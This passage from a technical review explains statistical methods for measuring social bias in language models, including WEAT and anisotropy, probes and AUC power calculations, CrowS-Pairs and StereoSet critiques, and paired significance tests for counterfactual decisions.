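Cosines are hard to interpret in these models because the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, sampled 2,000 vectors from GPT-2 and found an average cosine of 0.997, compared with 0.192 in their GloVe vectors. Practically any two words in GPT-2 therefore look almost identical. A few dimensions with very large values often dominate the calculation.

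An invented example shows the effect. Suppose two vector entries carry all the meaning, with "salary" at (1, 0), "wedding" at (0, 1), "John" at (2, 1) and "Amy" at (1, 2). We then add a third entry that is 10 for every word, and a fourth, unrelated to meaning, that is 3 for "salary" and "Amy" and −3 for "wedding" and "John". A positive association score means that the name is closer to "salary" than to "wedding".

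| Entries | John and salary | John and wedding | John's score | Amy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.447 | −0.447 |
| Three | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Four | 0.830 | 0.982 | −0.152 | 0.152 |

The third entry moves the cosines close to 1 and makes the gap between John and Amy 46 times smaller, but WEAT's effect size stays at 2. The fourth entry reverses the result, so that John appears to belong with weddings, and the effect size becomes −2.

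Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Wolfe and colleagues compared its smallest version with GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The average cosines between word lists were 0.97 to 0.99 in the small model and 0.18 to 0.49 in the large one. Even the test on flowers and insects found no significant effect in the small model, where the effect size was 0.42, compared with 1.65 in the large one. For young and old people's names, the effect size was −0.44 in the small model and 1.27 in the large one. A test on whether mental or physical illness is more temporary gave significant effects in opposite directions, −1.20 in the small model and 1.52 in the large one. Guo and Caliskan used the small version, so its narrow cone plausibly explains why GPT-2 looked the least biased of their four models.

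The simplest correction is to subtract the average vector from every vector, which removes the constant 10 in the example but not the 3 and −3. Another is to remove the few directions with the most variation, though the researcher then has to decide how many to remove. Ono and colleagues propose whitening, which avoids that decision:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks directions with high variance and stretches those with low variance, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Several transformations achieve this, and Ono and colleagues chose the one that moves the vectors least. They estimated μ and Σ for each model from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, then ran WEAT on the whitened vectors.

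When the ten original WEATs were applied to seven models, including GloVe, BERT and GPT-2, whitening changed more than 30 per cent of the 70 results from significant to non-significant or the reverse. Effect sizes moved in both directions. In the models with the narrowest cones, whitened cosines also agreed better with standard benchmarks of similarity in meaning. This supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it measures bias better. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including directions that may contain mostly noise. When it changes a test result, there is no independent measure of the model's true bias to show which result was right.

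### What happens when the design changes

Husse and Spitz compared SEAT, Tan and Celis's word-level version, CEAT and the blank-filling score across eight tests. They used ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and two newer models, OPT and BLOOM. They varied four choices where the methods allowed: names or group terms, templates or Reddit comments, word or sentence vectors, and cosines or probabilities.

They first found a programming error in the original SEAT code, which passed each sentence to ELMo as a single string instead of a list of words, so ELMo returned vectors for individual characters. Tan and Celis had used the same code and had the same error. Fixing it changed SEAT's effect size for the career test in ELMo from −0.38 to 1.38, and that of the word-level version from −0.10 to 1.41. The original SEAT paper had used ELMo's strange p-values as evidence that the test's assumptions fail in such models.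 The error invalidates that evidence, but it did not affect the inconsistent results for BERT and GPT.

In Husse and Spitz's SEAT tests of BERT, the career test gave 1.05, compared with −0.34 originally, a change from a weak bias to a strong one in the opposite direction. They nevertheless say that their results differed only slightly from the originals, and suggest that cleaner templates and a different version of the model may explain the differences.

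The table shows how much a single choice can matter in BERT. These are some of the largest changes, and many others were small.

| Choice | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From names to group terms | Race, pleasantness | 0.81 | −0.45 |
| From templates to Reddit | Race, pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| From sentence to word vector | White men, Black women, stereotypes | −0.53 | 1.49 |
| From average of word pieces to last piece | White men, Black women, stereotypes | 1.49 | 0.09 |
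| From a few general words to full lists (blank-filling) | Flowers, insects, pleasantness | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The fourth row concerns words that are not in a model's vocabulary. The model splits a name like "Latisha" into several pieces, each with its own vector, and the researcher must combine them or pick one. In the test with rarer names, the measured bias almost disappears if the researcher uses the last piece. The choice makes little difference in the career test, where BERT's score stays between 0.46 and 0.48, presumably because names like "John" and "Amy" are single pieces. Husse and Spitz conclude that the choice doesn't seem to matter, but it can affect results for the groups whose names are least common in the training text.

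SEAT and its word-level version differ only in which vector they use, but their scores across eight tests had a correlation of 0.84 in ELMo and −0.44 in BERT. With eight tests, a correlation has to reach about ±0.71 to be significant, so the BERT figure is compatible with no relationship and doesn't support the idea that the two versions measure the same thing.

For gender, Husse and Spitz recommend group terms such as "woman", since names also suggest ethnicity and age. For race, they found names more effective because suitable single-word terms are scarce. They prefer word vectors to sentence vectors, and could not settle whether templates or real sentences are better. They also consider cosines more robust than blank-filling, although the inventors of blank-filling concluded the opposite. The blank-filling score became unstable with the full word lists because BERT gives rare words extremely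 low probabilities. Since they tested only one probability-based method, this is a reason to distrust that score with rare words but not probabilities in general.

### Projection in large generative models

Recent work on larger models often projects vectors onto a direction for a quality such as pleasantness, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for gender, rather than comparing words by cosine. A dimension with huge values affects the result only if the chosen direction has a component along it.

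Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, did this with two versions of Llama 3 and with Mistral and Qwen2.5, all open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to separate the vectors of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from WEAT. The classifier's weights form the pleasantness direction v, and the pleasantness of a vector E is

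$$u(E)=E\cdot v$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate 50 words perfectly, so the researchers checked their direction against human ratings of other words. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.87 when they used the vector for the last piece of each word, but only between 0.37 and 0.71 when they used the first. These models process text from left to right, so only the last piece's vector reflects the whole word.

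They then gave the models descriptions of a person that combined twelve attributes, such as race, age, weight and religion, and measured the pleasantness, u, of the vector for the word "person". If a model treated all groups alike, changing "white" to "black" would not move that vector along the pleasantness direction. Global-VF measures bias as the variance of u over all the descriptions. Local-VF has the same form as WEAT's effect size. It is the difference in mean u between descriptions with one value of an attribute and descriptions with its opposite, divided by the standard deviation of u.

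Zhang and colleagues used these measures to study what happens when a user asks a model to reconsider its answer and make sure it doesn't rely on stereotypes. Global-VF fell by 73 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, mostly in the middle and later layers. Because Global-VF is a variance, a fall of 75 per cent means the standard deviation halved. The models' answers also changed; Qwen2.5, for example, switched 90 per cent of its answers from biased options to a neutral one.

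The instruction about stereotypes can't have caused all of this, since Global-VF fell by 69 per cent on average even when the request to reconsider came without guidance. The second request also adds the same text for every description, and a longer shared context could make the vectors more alike in every direction, including pleasantness. Measuring the variance along a few unrelated directions would help separate the two explanations.

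In all four models, Local-VF fell for most attributes but rose for some. Zhang and colleagues interpret the increases as reflection making certain biases worse, but they could also result from a smaller standard deviation. If the gap in pleasantness between two groups shrinks by 40 per cent while the standard deviation halves, Local-VF rises by 20 per cent, even though the model now places the groups closer together. The raw differences would show whether the gaps actually widened.

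*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) combines older approaches, using template sentences and a gender direction in BERT to measure how clues in a sentence change the model's internal representation of gender. Template probabilities show only the model's final prediction, and a gender direction alone does not show the effect of context. The paper's subtitle, *When BERT Ignores Explicit Gender Cues*, describes a failure that a test using bland sentences would miss, because those sentences contain no such cues.

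## Classifiers trained on hidden states and their power to detect bias

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to find a pleasantness direction. More often, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to find out whether a model's hidden states reveal a property such as the gender of the person in a text.

### How a probe works

To build a gender probe, a researcher collects texts labelled "male" or "female", runs them through the model and saves one hidden state h for each text, often the average over its words. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds up the results:

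$$\text{score}(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until male texts tend to score higher than female ones. The researcher then scores texts that were not used in training.

The usual summary of these scores is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen male text scores higher than a randomly chosen female text, with ties counting as half. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three male texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three female texts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The male text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

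### Encoding, use and unfairness

A high AUC in telling "he" from "she" means that the model's hidden states encode gender. Any competent model must encode it to continue a story about Amy with "she", so a high AUC is not evidence of bias. It also doesn't show whether the model uses gender in a particular task, or whether that use is unfair. A model can fairly use Amy's gender to choose her pronoun, but it would be unfair to mark down her job application because of it.

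In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and checking whether the model's word predictions got worse. They trained a probe to predict the property, subtracted the direction it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

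The probes recognised the start of a phrase from BERT's hidden states 85 per cent of the time (guessing gives 59 per cent), but BERT's word predictions stayed about 94 per cent accurate after that information was removed. Probes for basic parts of speech were 92 per cent accurate, and removing that information cut BERT's accuracy to 62 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when random directions were removed. BERT encoded both properties, but at the point of removal it relied only on parts of speech. The method can remove more than the property it targets. For one grammatical property it removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random also ruined the predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes more precise ways to remove a property.

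In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the same idea to race and gender in models that screen job applicants. With short prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, the open models they tested showed almost no bias. When the prompt included details about a real company, Mistral Small recommended interviews for Black candidates 11 percentage points more often than for White ones. Karvonen and Marks then moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the groups along the race and gender directions. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, so the models had been using those directions. Mistral Small presumably also encoded race under the short prompts, even though race hardly affected its decisions there, so a probe's AUC could not have predicted the difference in bias between the prompts.

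*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found that switching off about 5 per cent of the neurons in the smallest GPT-2 reduced a stereotype probe's accuracy from 73 per cent to chance but barely changed the model's preference for stereotyped sentences. This doesn't prove that the model made no use of the information the probe detected. A model may hold the same information in several places, so its behaviour can survive the loss of one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

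### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe with enough parameters can memorise which label goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels have no meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

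For parts of speech in ELMo, a linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3 per cent accurate on the real labels but also 92.8 per cent accurate on the random ones. The network's high accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have learned almost any labelling of those words.

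*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that choosing the most selective probe just favours probes that are bad at memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task also depends on the hidden states, so it does not isolate the probe's own contribution. An alternative is to measure how much information is needed to reconstruct the labels from the hidden states. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case where the real and control tasks had similar accuracies, 97.5 and 91.9 per cent, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to encode and the random labels took 470.

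Some recent studies of stereotypes include such controls. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses Hewitt and Liang's random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels and also trains a classifier on the letters of the text alone. The text-only control matters most when the texts name the group, because a classifier can find the words "he" and "she" without hidden states.

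Badly matched texts can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. In *CogBias* (2026), a probe separated biased from unbiased conditions with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but only the unbiased prompts contained an instruction to decide on objective facts, and the probe had learned to detect that instruction. When both conditions had matching instructions, the probe for social biases was 93.9 per cent accurate.

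### How the AUC depends on the texts

A sound probe can still give very different results for the same model, depending on the texts used. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports an AUC close to 1.0 when every text contains a group marker such as "man" or "woman", but about 0.55 to 0.75 on more realistic collections where few texts do.

Hai and Li's formula for the best possible AUC depends on the marked share α and the separation s. The marked share is the proportion of texts with a marker. The separation is the distance between the centres of the two groups' hidden states, measured in within-group standard deviations. They assume that unmarked texts lie halfway between the groups and have random labels.

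Now pick one text from each group. Both are marked with probability α², and their average scores are then s apart. Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α), which halves the gap. If neither is marked, the probe can only guess. Adding up the three cases gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha)=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

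where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When the groups are far apart, both Φ terms are almost 1. With a marked share of 0.3, the best possible AUC is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755.

Hai and Li tested this on gender, race, religion and age in six open-weight models. For each kind of bias, they made 340 pairs of template sentences that differed only in the marker, such as "Christian colleague" and "Muslim colleague", and 680 unmarked sentences about a "person" or "individual". They trained linear probes on hidden states from the middle layer, putting all sentences with the same context in either the training data or the test data. The table gives their results for gender.

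| Model | Separation | AUC, all texts marked | AUC, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.4 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 14.2 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4 | 1.000 | 0.691 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.7 | 1.000 | 0.715 |
| BERT | 13.3 | 1.000 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 1.000 | 0.686 |

Results for race, religion and age followed the same pattern, with AUCs of 1.000 when every text was marked and 0.698 to 0.729 when 30 per cent were. The models can't be ranked by an AUC of 1.000, because any separation above about 4 produces it. The separations are also partly due to the templates. When another language model rewrote the sentences more naturally, the separations fell by about half or more, including a drop from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5.

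The formula predicted the AUC well at nine marked shares. The average error was typically 0.015 and never above 0.048 for any combination of model and bias. This is good evidence for the effect of the marked share but hardly tests the effect of separation, because all separations above about 6 give nearly the same curve.

The drop from 1.0 to about 0.7 also has little to do with the models. At a marked share of 0.3, a program that only searched for the marker words would average an AUC of 0.755, slightly better than any of the probes. No classifier could do better on average, because Hai and Li labelled the unmarked sentences at random. More complex probes did not help for the same reason, and two kinds of nonlinear probe usually had lower AUCs than the linear one.

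### The smallest detectable share

If few texts contain markers, the AUC may be too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance. Hai and Li calculate the smallest marked share at which a test has a given statistical power. When the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUC on held-out texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}$$

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts in the two groups. With 100 held-out texts, 50 per group, this is 0.058. For a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the observed AUC has to exceed 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. To pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true AUC has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, at about 0.644. If the separation is 8, the exact AUC formula reaches 0.644 at a marked share of about 0.16, or 16 of the 100 texts.

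Hai and Li also give a shorter formula, in which n is the number of held-out texts:

$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{2.05\,(1.645+0.842)}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

For the same example, it gives 5.1/80, or about 0.06. At that share, the test would detect the difference less than 30 per cent of the time, rather than 80 per cent.

The short formula assumes that the AUC rises in proportion to the separation, which is roughly true only while the groups overlap. Hai and Li's abstract presents it without this limit, but their appendix derives it for "moderate" separations and states that above about 6 the detectable share no longer depends on separation. All 24 separations they measured on templates were above 8, so the short formula applies to none of them. Here are both results for 100 held-out texts:

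| Separation | Short formula | Exact AUC formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The detectable share of 0.16 is optimistic because it assumes the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed a marked share 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum. Many researchers also use cross-validation, in which each text takes a turn in the test set, and this makes the AUC vary more than the formula for σ₀ implies. Hai and Li multiply σ₀ by 1.4 to compensate, which raises the detectable share in the example to 0.23. When they repeated cross-validation five times on pure noise and treated the repeats as independent, they falsely detected a difference 22 to 37 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

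### Reporting a null result

Before training a probe, a researcher should decide on the smallest separation that would matter, count the marked texts, and use the exact formula to find how many held-out texts the test needs. If the collection is smaller than that, the test is underpowered, and a non-significant result should not count as evidence that the model is unbiased. If it is large enough, a non-significant result is evidence that any separation between the groups is smaller than the chosen minimum, at least in that layer and for a linear probe.

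With a marked share of 0.05 and a separation of 8, the test needs about 875 held-out texts, or about 1,700 with cross-validation. Alternatively, the researcher can add more marked texts. Probes that predict a model's behaviour can also fail when they have too few examples. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would choose a stereotyped answer, but its largest model made too few errors for the probes to learn from.

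Under this rule, a conclusion of "little bias" can only mean that the model encodes little difference between the groups. Hai and Li acknowledge that detecting markers is not evidence of harm, and their theory doesn't establish how large a separation must be to matter. For explicit markers, a convincing null result would be alarming because it would suggest that the model cannot tell "man" from "woman".

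One of their additional experiments comes closer to measuring a stereotype. They applied a gender probe trained only on marked sentences to 160 unmarked sentences about people in 16 occupations. The scores separated mostly male from mostly female occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The training pairs put men and women in identical contexts, so the probe can't have learned the stereotype from its labels. The reported p-values are too low because they were calculated as if the 160 sentences were independent. With 16 independent occupations, an AUC must reach about 0.75 to be significant. Qwen2.5's 0.87 meets that threshold, but the lowest result, 0.69, does not.

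Probes trained directly on the occupations' stereotypes had an AUC of 1.000 in every model. Hai and Li conclude that the models fully encode these stereotypes. But sentences about the same occupation could appear in both training and test data, so the probes may have memorised the labels of individual occupations, such as "carpenter" and "nurse". A control task with random labels for the occupations would test this.

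### Comparing attention patterns

A probe can find information in a layer but does not show which part of the model put it there. *Augmenting Bias Detection in LLMs Using Topological Data Analysis* (Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) looked for bias in GPT-2's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words. For each text, a head produces a matrix of attention weights.

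The study used 2,123 examples from StereoSet, a collection in which a sentence mentioning a group has three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. It treated each attention matrix as a network of words, removed the connections from weakest to strongest, and recorded the weights at which the network broke into pieces or lost a loop. The Wasserstein distance compares two networks by matching their recorded weights in order and averaging the squared differences. If one network has weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and another has 0.2 and 0.5, the distance is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025.

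For each head and group, they measured how far the networks in each set of continuations lay from their average, and calculated

$$S=\frac{\sigma_A^2-\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_I^2}$$

Here σ² is the average distance for anti-stereotyped (A), stereotyped (S) or irrelevant (I) texts. A positive score means that the stereotyped texts produce more uniform attention patterns, which is taken as a sign that the head has learned the stereotype better. A permutation test swaps stereotyped and anti-stereotyped texts to get a p-value, and the final score is S multiplied by 1 − p.

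High scores clustered in certain heads, which the researchers call hot spots, and the hot spots for gender were near those for profession. The average score across the groups in each category did not differ significantly from zero, but scores varied widely between groups. "Sister" averaged 1.94, with individual heads ranging from −1.17 to 18.97, while "Norway" averaged −1.64.

The link from these scores to bias is weak. Attention patterns also depend on sentence length and grammar, so stereotyped continuations could be more uniform just because their wording is more alike. The p-value removes little noise because the test is one-sided, in the direction of the observed score. A score due to chance will usually have a p-value below 0.5 and keep more than half its size. With many heads and groups, some heads will also have extreme scores by chance, and Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut did not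 check whether the same hot spots appear with new sentences. They caution that the score has no direct connection to GPT-2's output and recommend it only for comparing groups. Switching off the hot spots and measuring the change in GPT-2's choices would test whether those heads contribute to biased behaviour.

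## Significance tests on a model's choices, scores and word probabilities

Hidden states and attention patterns are only indirect evidence of what a model does. Researchers can also test the sentence probabilities, yes-or-no decisions or scores it produces. The right significance test depends on the kind of data and on whether each text appears once for every group.

### Preferences between sentences

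For *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), American crowd workers wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Other workers checked them, leaving 1,508 pairs that cover nine kinds of bias. In most pairs, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other applies the same words to an advantaged group.

One pair might be "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". The method hides the shared words one at a time and adds up the log probabilities that a model like BERT gives them:

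$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{u\in U}\log p(u\mid\text{all other words in }S)$$

U contains the words that both sentences share, such as "football" and "friend". The score leaves out the names because "John" is more common in the training text, which would make the first sentence more probable regardless of what the model had learned about either group.

The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher. A model with no preference should get about 50 per cent. The binomial test treats each pair as the toss of a fair coin. If the model prefers the stereotyped sentence in k of n pairs, and k is more than half of n, the p-value is

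$$p=2\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

The table gives some of the published percentages for BERT. The last column applies the binomial test to them.

| Category | Pairs | Stereotyped sentence preferred | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 516 | 58.1% | 0.0003 |
| Gender | 262 | 58.0% | 0.01 |
| Religion | 105 | 71.4% | below 0.0001 |
| Age | 87 | 55.2% | 0.39 |
| Disability | 60 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
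| All nine categories | 1,508 | 60.5% | below 0.0001 |

Nangia and colleagues concluded that BERT and two related models substantially favour stereotyped sentences in every category. For BERT, seven of the nine categories have a p-value below 0.05, but only four remain significant after Holm's correction. The tests on small categories have little power. With 60 pairs, a model has to favour the stereotyped sentence in at least 65 per cent of them for the result to be significant.

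The percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence counts every preference equally, however slight. A model that assigns the stereotyped sentence a very slightly higher probability in every pair scores 100 per cent, while one with strong preferences in both directions can score 50 per cent.

Some of the pairs are also flawed. One of the published examples compares "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" with "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". The word "the" is improbable before "Canada", so a model can prefer the first sentence for its grammar alone. A pair in the disability category contrasts "mentally ill people" with "White people", which mixes disability with race. To pass the checks, a pair needed approval from only three of six people, one of whom was its writer.

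About 15 per cent of the pairs contain a sentence that contradicts a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, preferred the more stereotyped sentence in only 51.4 per cent of these pairs, compared with 66.3 per cent of the ordinary pairs. This pattern would arise if RoBERTa also had a general preference for sentences about disadvantaged groups, which would raise its score in ordinary pairs and lower it in the contradicting ones. If the two preferences add up, the preference for stereotypes adds about 9 points to the score of each model, although the overall scores are 60.5 for BERT and 64.1 for RoBERTa. This estimate is rough because there are only 218 contradicting pairs.

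Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, wanted to distinguish an unbiased model from one that has learned nothing, since both would get 50 per cent. This is the purpose of the irrelevant continuation in each of their 16,995 examples. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. They combine the two as

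$$\text{icat}=\text{lms}\times\frac{\min(\text{ss},\,100-\text{ss})}{50}$$

A perfect model scores 100, and one that chooses at random scores 50. Models can get the same combined score for different reasons. A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 72, as does a less capable model with an lms of 72 and no preference for stereotypes.

StereoSet's overall stereotype score (ss) is an average over groups and professions, so opposite preferences can cancel out. If a model chooses the stereotype 90 per cent of the time for one group and 10 per cent of the time for another, its average ss is 50. StereoSet also compares the probabilities of the words that differ, such as "overbearing" and "accomplished" in a sentence about a mother, which favours common words. Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers check samples from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and 80 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs examples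 passed, compared with 62 per cent of the StereoSet examples.

Models that predict only the next word can't easily score the shared words alone, because some of those words come before the name. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can use CrowS-Pairs with such models by comparing log probabilities. But comparing whole sentences lets the frequency of "John" affect the result again.

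CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are old, but researchers still use them. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, for example, relied on StereoSet in 2026. According to Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), recent models get near-perfect results on well-known bias tests, most of which only require them to recognise stereotypes. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) objects that the two datasets show whether a model associates a group with a stereotype, not whether the stereotype changes its decisions.

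An alternative is to count how often each group appears in a model's own writing, which *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) calls demographic representation. Researchers at the University of Washington (2026) studied children's stories about talking animals written by six leading models. They found that 41 per cent of the characters were male, 2 per cent were female and the rest had no clear gender, so about 95 per cent of the gendered characters were male. A binomial test of this share against 50 per cent would treat every character as independent, although several may come from the same story.

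*Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation* (Le Jeune and Rivera Campos, 2026) reports that the 23 models tested wrote more than 650,000 stories in total, and that every model produced harmful stereotypes in some of them. That is about 28,000 stories per model, so even a model that rarely used stereotypes would probably have produced some.

### Yes-or-no decisions

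Suppose that a model decides on 400 job applications twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B. These are 400 counterfactual pairs, since the two versions are otherwise identical. The numbers are invented:

| | B version accepted | B version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version accepted | 187 | 27 | 214 |
| A version rejected | 13 | 173 | 186 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

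The model accepts 53.5 per cent of the A versions and 50 per cent of the B versions. An unpaired test treats these as two separate groups of 400 applicants. It divides the difference by its standard error, using the overall acceptance rate of 51.75 per cent:

$$z=\frac{0.535-0.500}{\sqrt{0.5175\times0.4825\times\frac{2}{400}}}=0.99$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.32. McNemar's test, which is for paired data, uses only the 40 pairs in which the decisions differ. If the name had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B. The test compares the two counts, b = 27 and c = 13:

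$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{14}{\sqrt{40}}=2.21$$

The p-value is now about 0.03. An exact version, which is just the binomial test applied to the 40 pairs, gives 0.04.

Pairing helps because most of the variation in the decisions comes from how strong the applications are. The unpaired test treats this variation as noise. McNemar's test avoids this by comparing each application with itself. If ρ is the correlation between the two decisions in a pair, pairing reduces the number of applications needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ). Here ρ is 0.80, so an unpaired test would need about five times as many applications. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches for 40 pairs of models on a standard set of benchmark questions and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

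McNemar's test has little power when few decisions differ. With five differing pairs, even a 5–0 split gives an exact p-value of 0.06. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used the test to compare how well models answered exam questions when given different personas, such as a man or a woman. Only 5 of 720 tests were significant, and 2 after correction. If the tests had been independent and able to reach any p-value, chance alone should have produced about 36 significant results. The low number may mean many of the tests had too few differing answers to detect a difference between personas.

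Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a selection process is suspect if one group's acceptance rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. In the example, the ratio is 50/53.5, or 0.93, so the model passes despite the significant difference. A model can also fail the rule without a significant difference. If it accepts 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.70, but an unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.34.

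### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires a system to accept the same share of each group. If D = 1 means that the system accepts someone, the gap in demographic parity is

$$P(D=1\mid A)-P(D=1\mid B)$$

Equalised odds takes account of who is qualified. Let Y = 1 mean that a person is qualified and Y = 0 that they are not. There are then two gaps, both of which should be zero:

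$$P(D=1\mid A,Y=y)-P(D=1\mid B,Y=y),\qquad y=0,1$$

These invented results for 400 real applicants satisfy equalised odds but not demographic parity:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 20 of 100 | 30 of 150 |
| All applicants accepted | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

The demographic parity gap is 15 percentage points (p = 0.002) because group B has fewer qualified applicants. Whether that makes the system unfair depends partly on why there are fewer and on who decided what counts as qualified, and a significance test can't determine either.

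Equalised odds is also harder to test because it requires reliable information about who is qualified and divides the data into smaller groups. With 100 qualified applicants in one group and 50 in the other, a test has 80 per cent power only if their acceptance rates differ by at least about 19 points.

Both versions in a counterfactual pair have the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain a gap in demographic parity. The gap can still be zero when equalised odds fails, for example if a model favours group A among qualified applicants and group B among unqualified ones, and the two effects cancel.

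### Scores and their distributions

When a model gives scores instead of decisions, a paired t-test can compare the two versions by dividing their average difference by its standard error. Rank tests use the order of the values. For paired scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. For unpaired scores, the Mann–Whitney test checks whether the AUC, the measure used with probes, differs from 0.5.

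The paired t-test and the signed-rank test can disagree completely. Suppose a model scores 20 pairs of applications, each from a man and a woman, on a 100-point scale. It gives the woman one point more than the man in 19 pairs and 19 points less in the other. The average difference is zero, so the t-test gives a p-value of 1. The signed-rank test gives 0.0004 because nearly all the differences have the same direction. The signed-rank result describes the typical applicant better, but it gives little weight to the 19-point difference, which may have lost that woman a job.

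Neither test reliably detects opposite effects. Here are the scores that two imaginary models give to applications from engineers and nurses, with equal numbers of each:

| | Engineer, male name | Engineer, female name | Nurse, male name | Nurse, female name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Both models give men and women the same average score, 6, so a t-test shows no significant difference between the groups. The signed-rank test also shows none, because the positive and negative differences balance.

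A test of whole distributions can detect the bias in model 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the score at which the two groups' cumulative shares differ most. Half the men score 5 or less, but none of the women do, so the largest gap is 0.5. (The usual p-value assumes unpaired data. With pairs, a researcher can instead swap the male and female labels at random within each pair and recompute the gap.)

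Model 2 has larger biases, but the same test does not detect them because men's and women's scores have identical distributions. Half of each group scores 5 and the other half scores 7. Detecting the biases would require separate tests for engineers and nurses, or a regression that lets the effect of gender differ between jobs.

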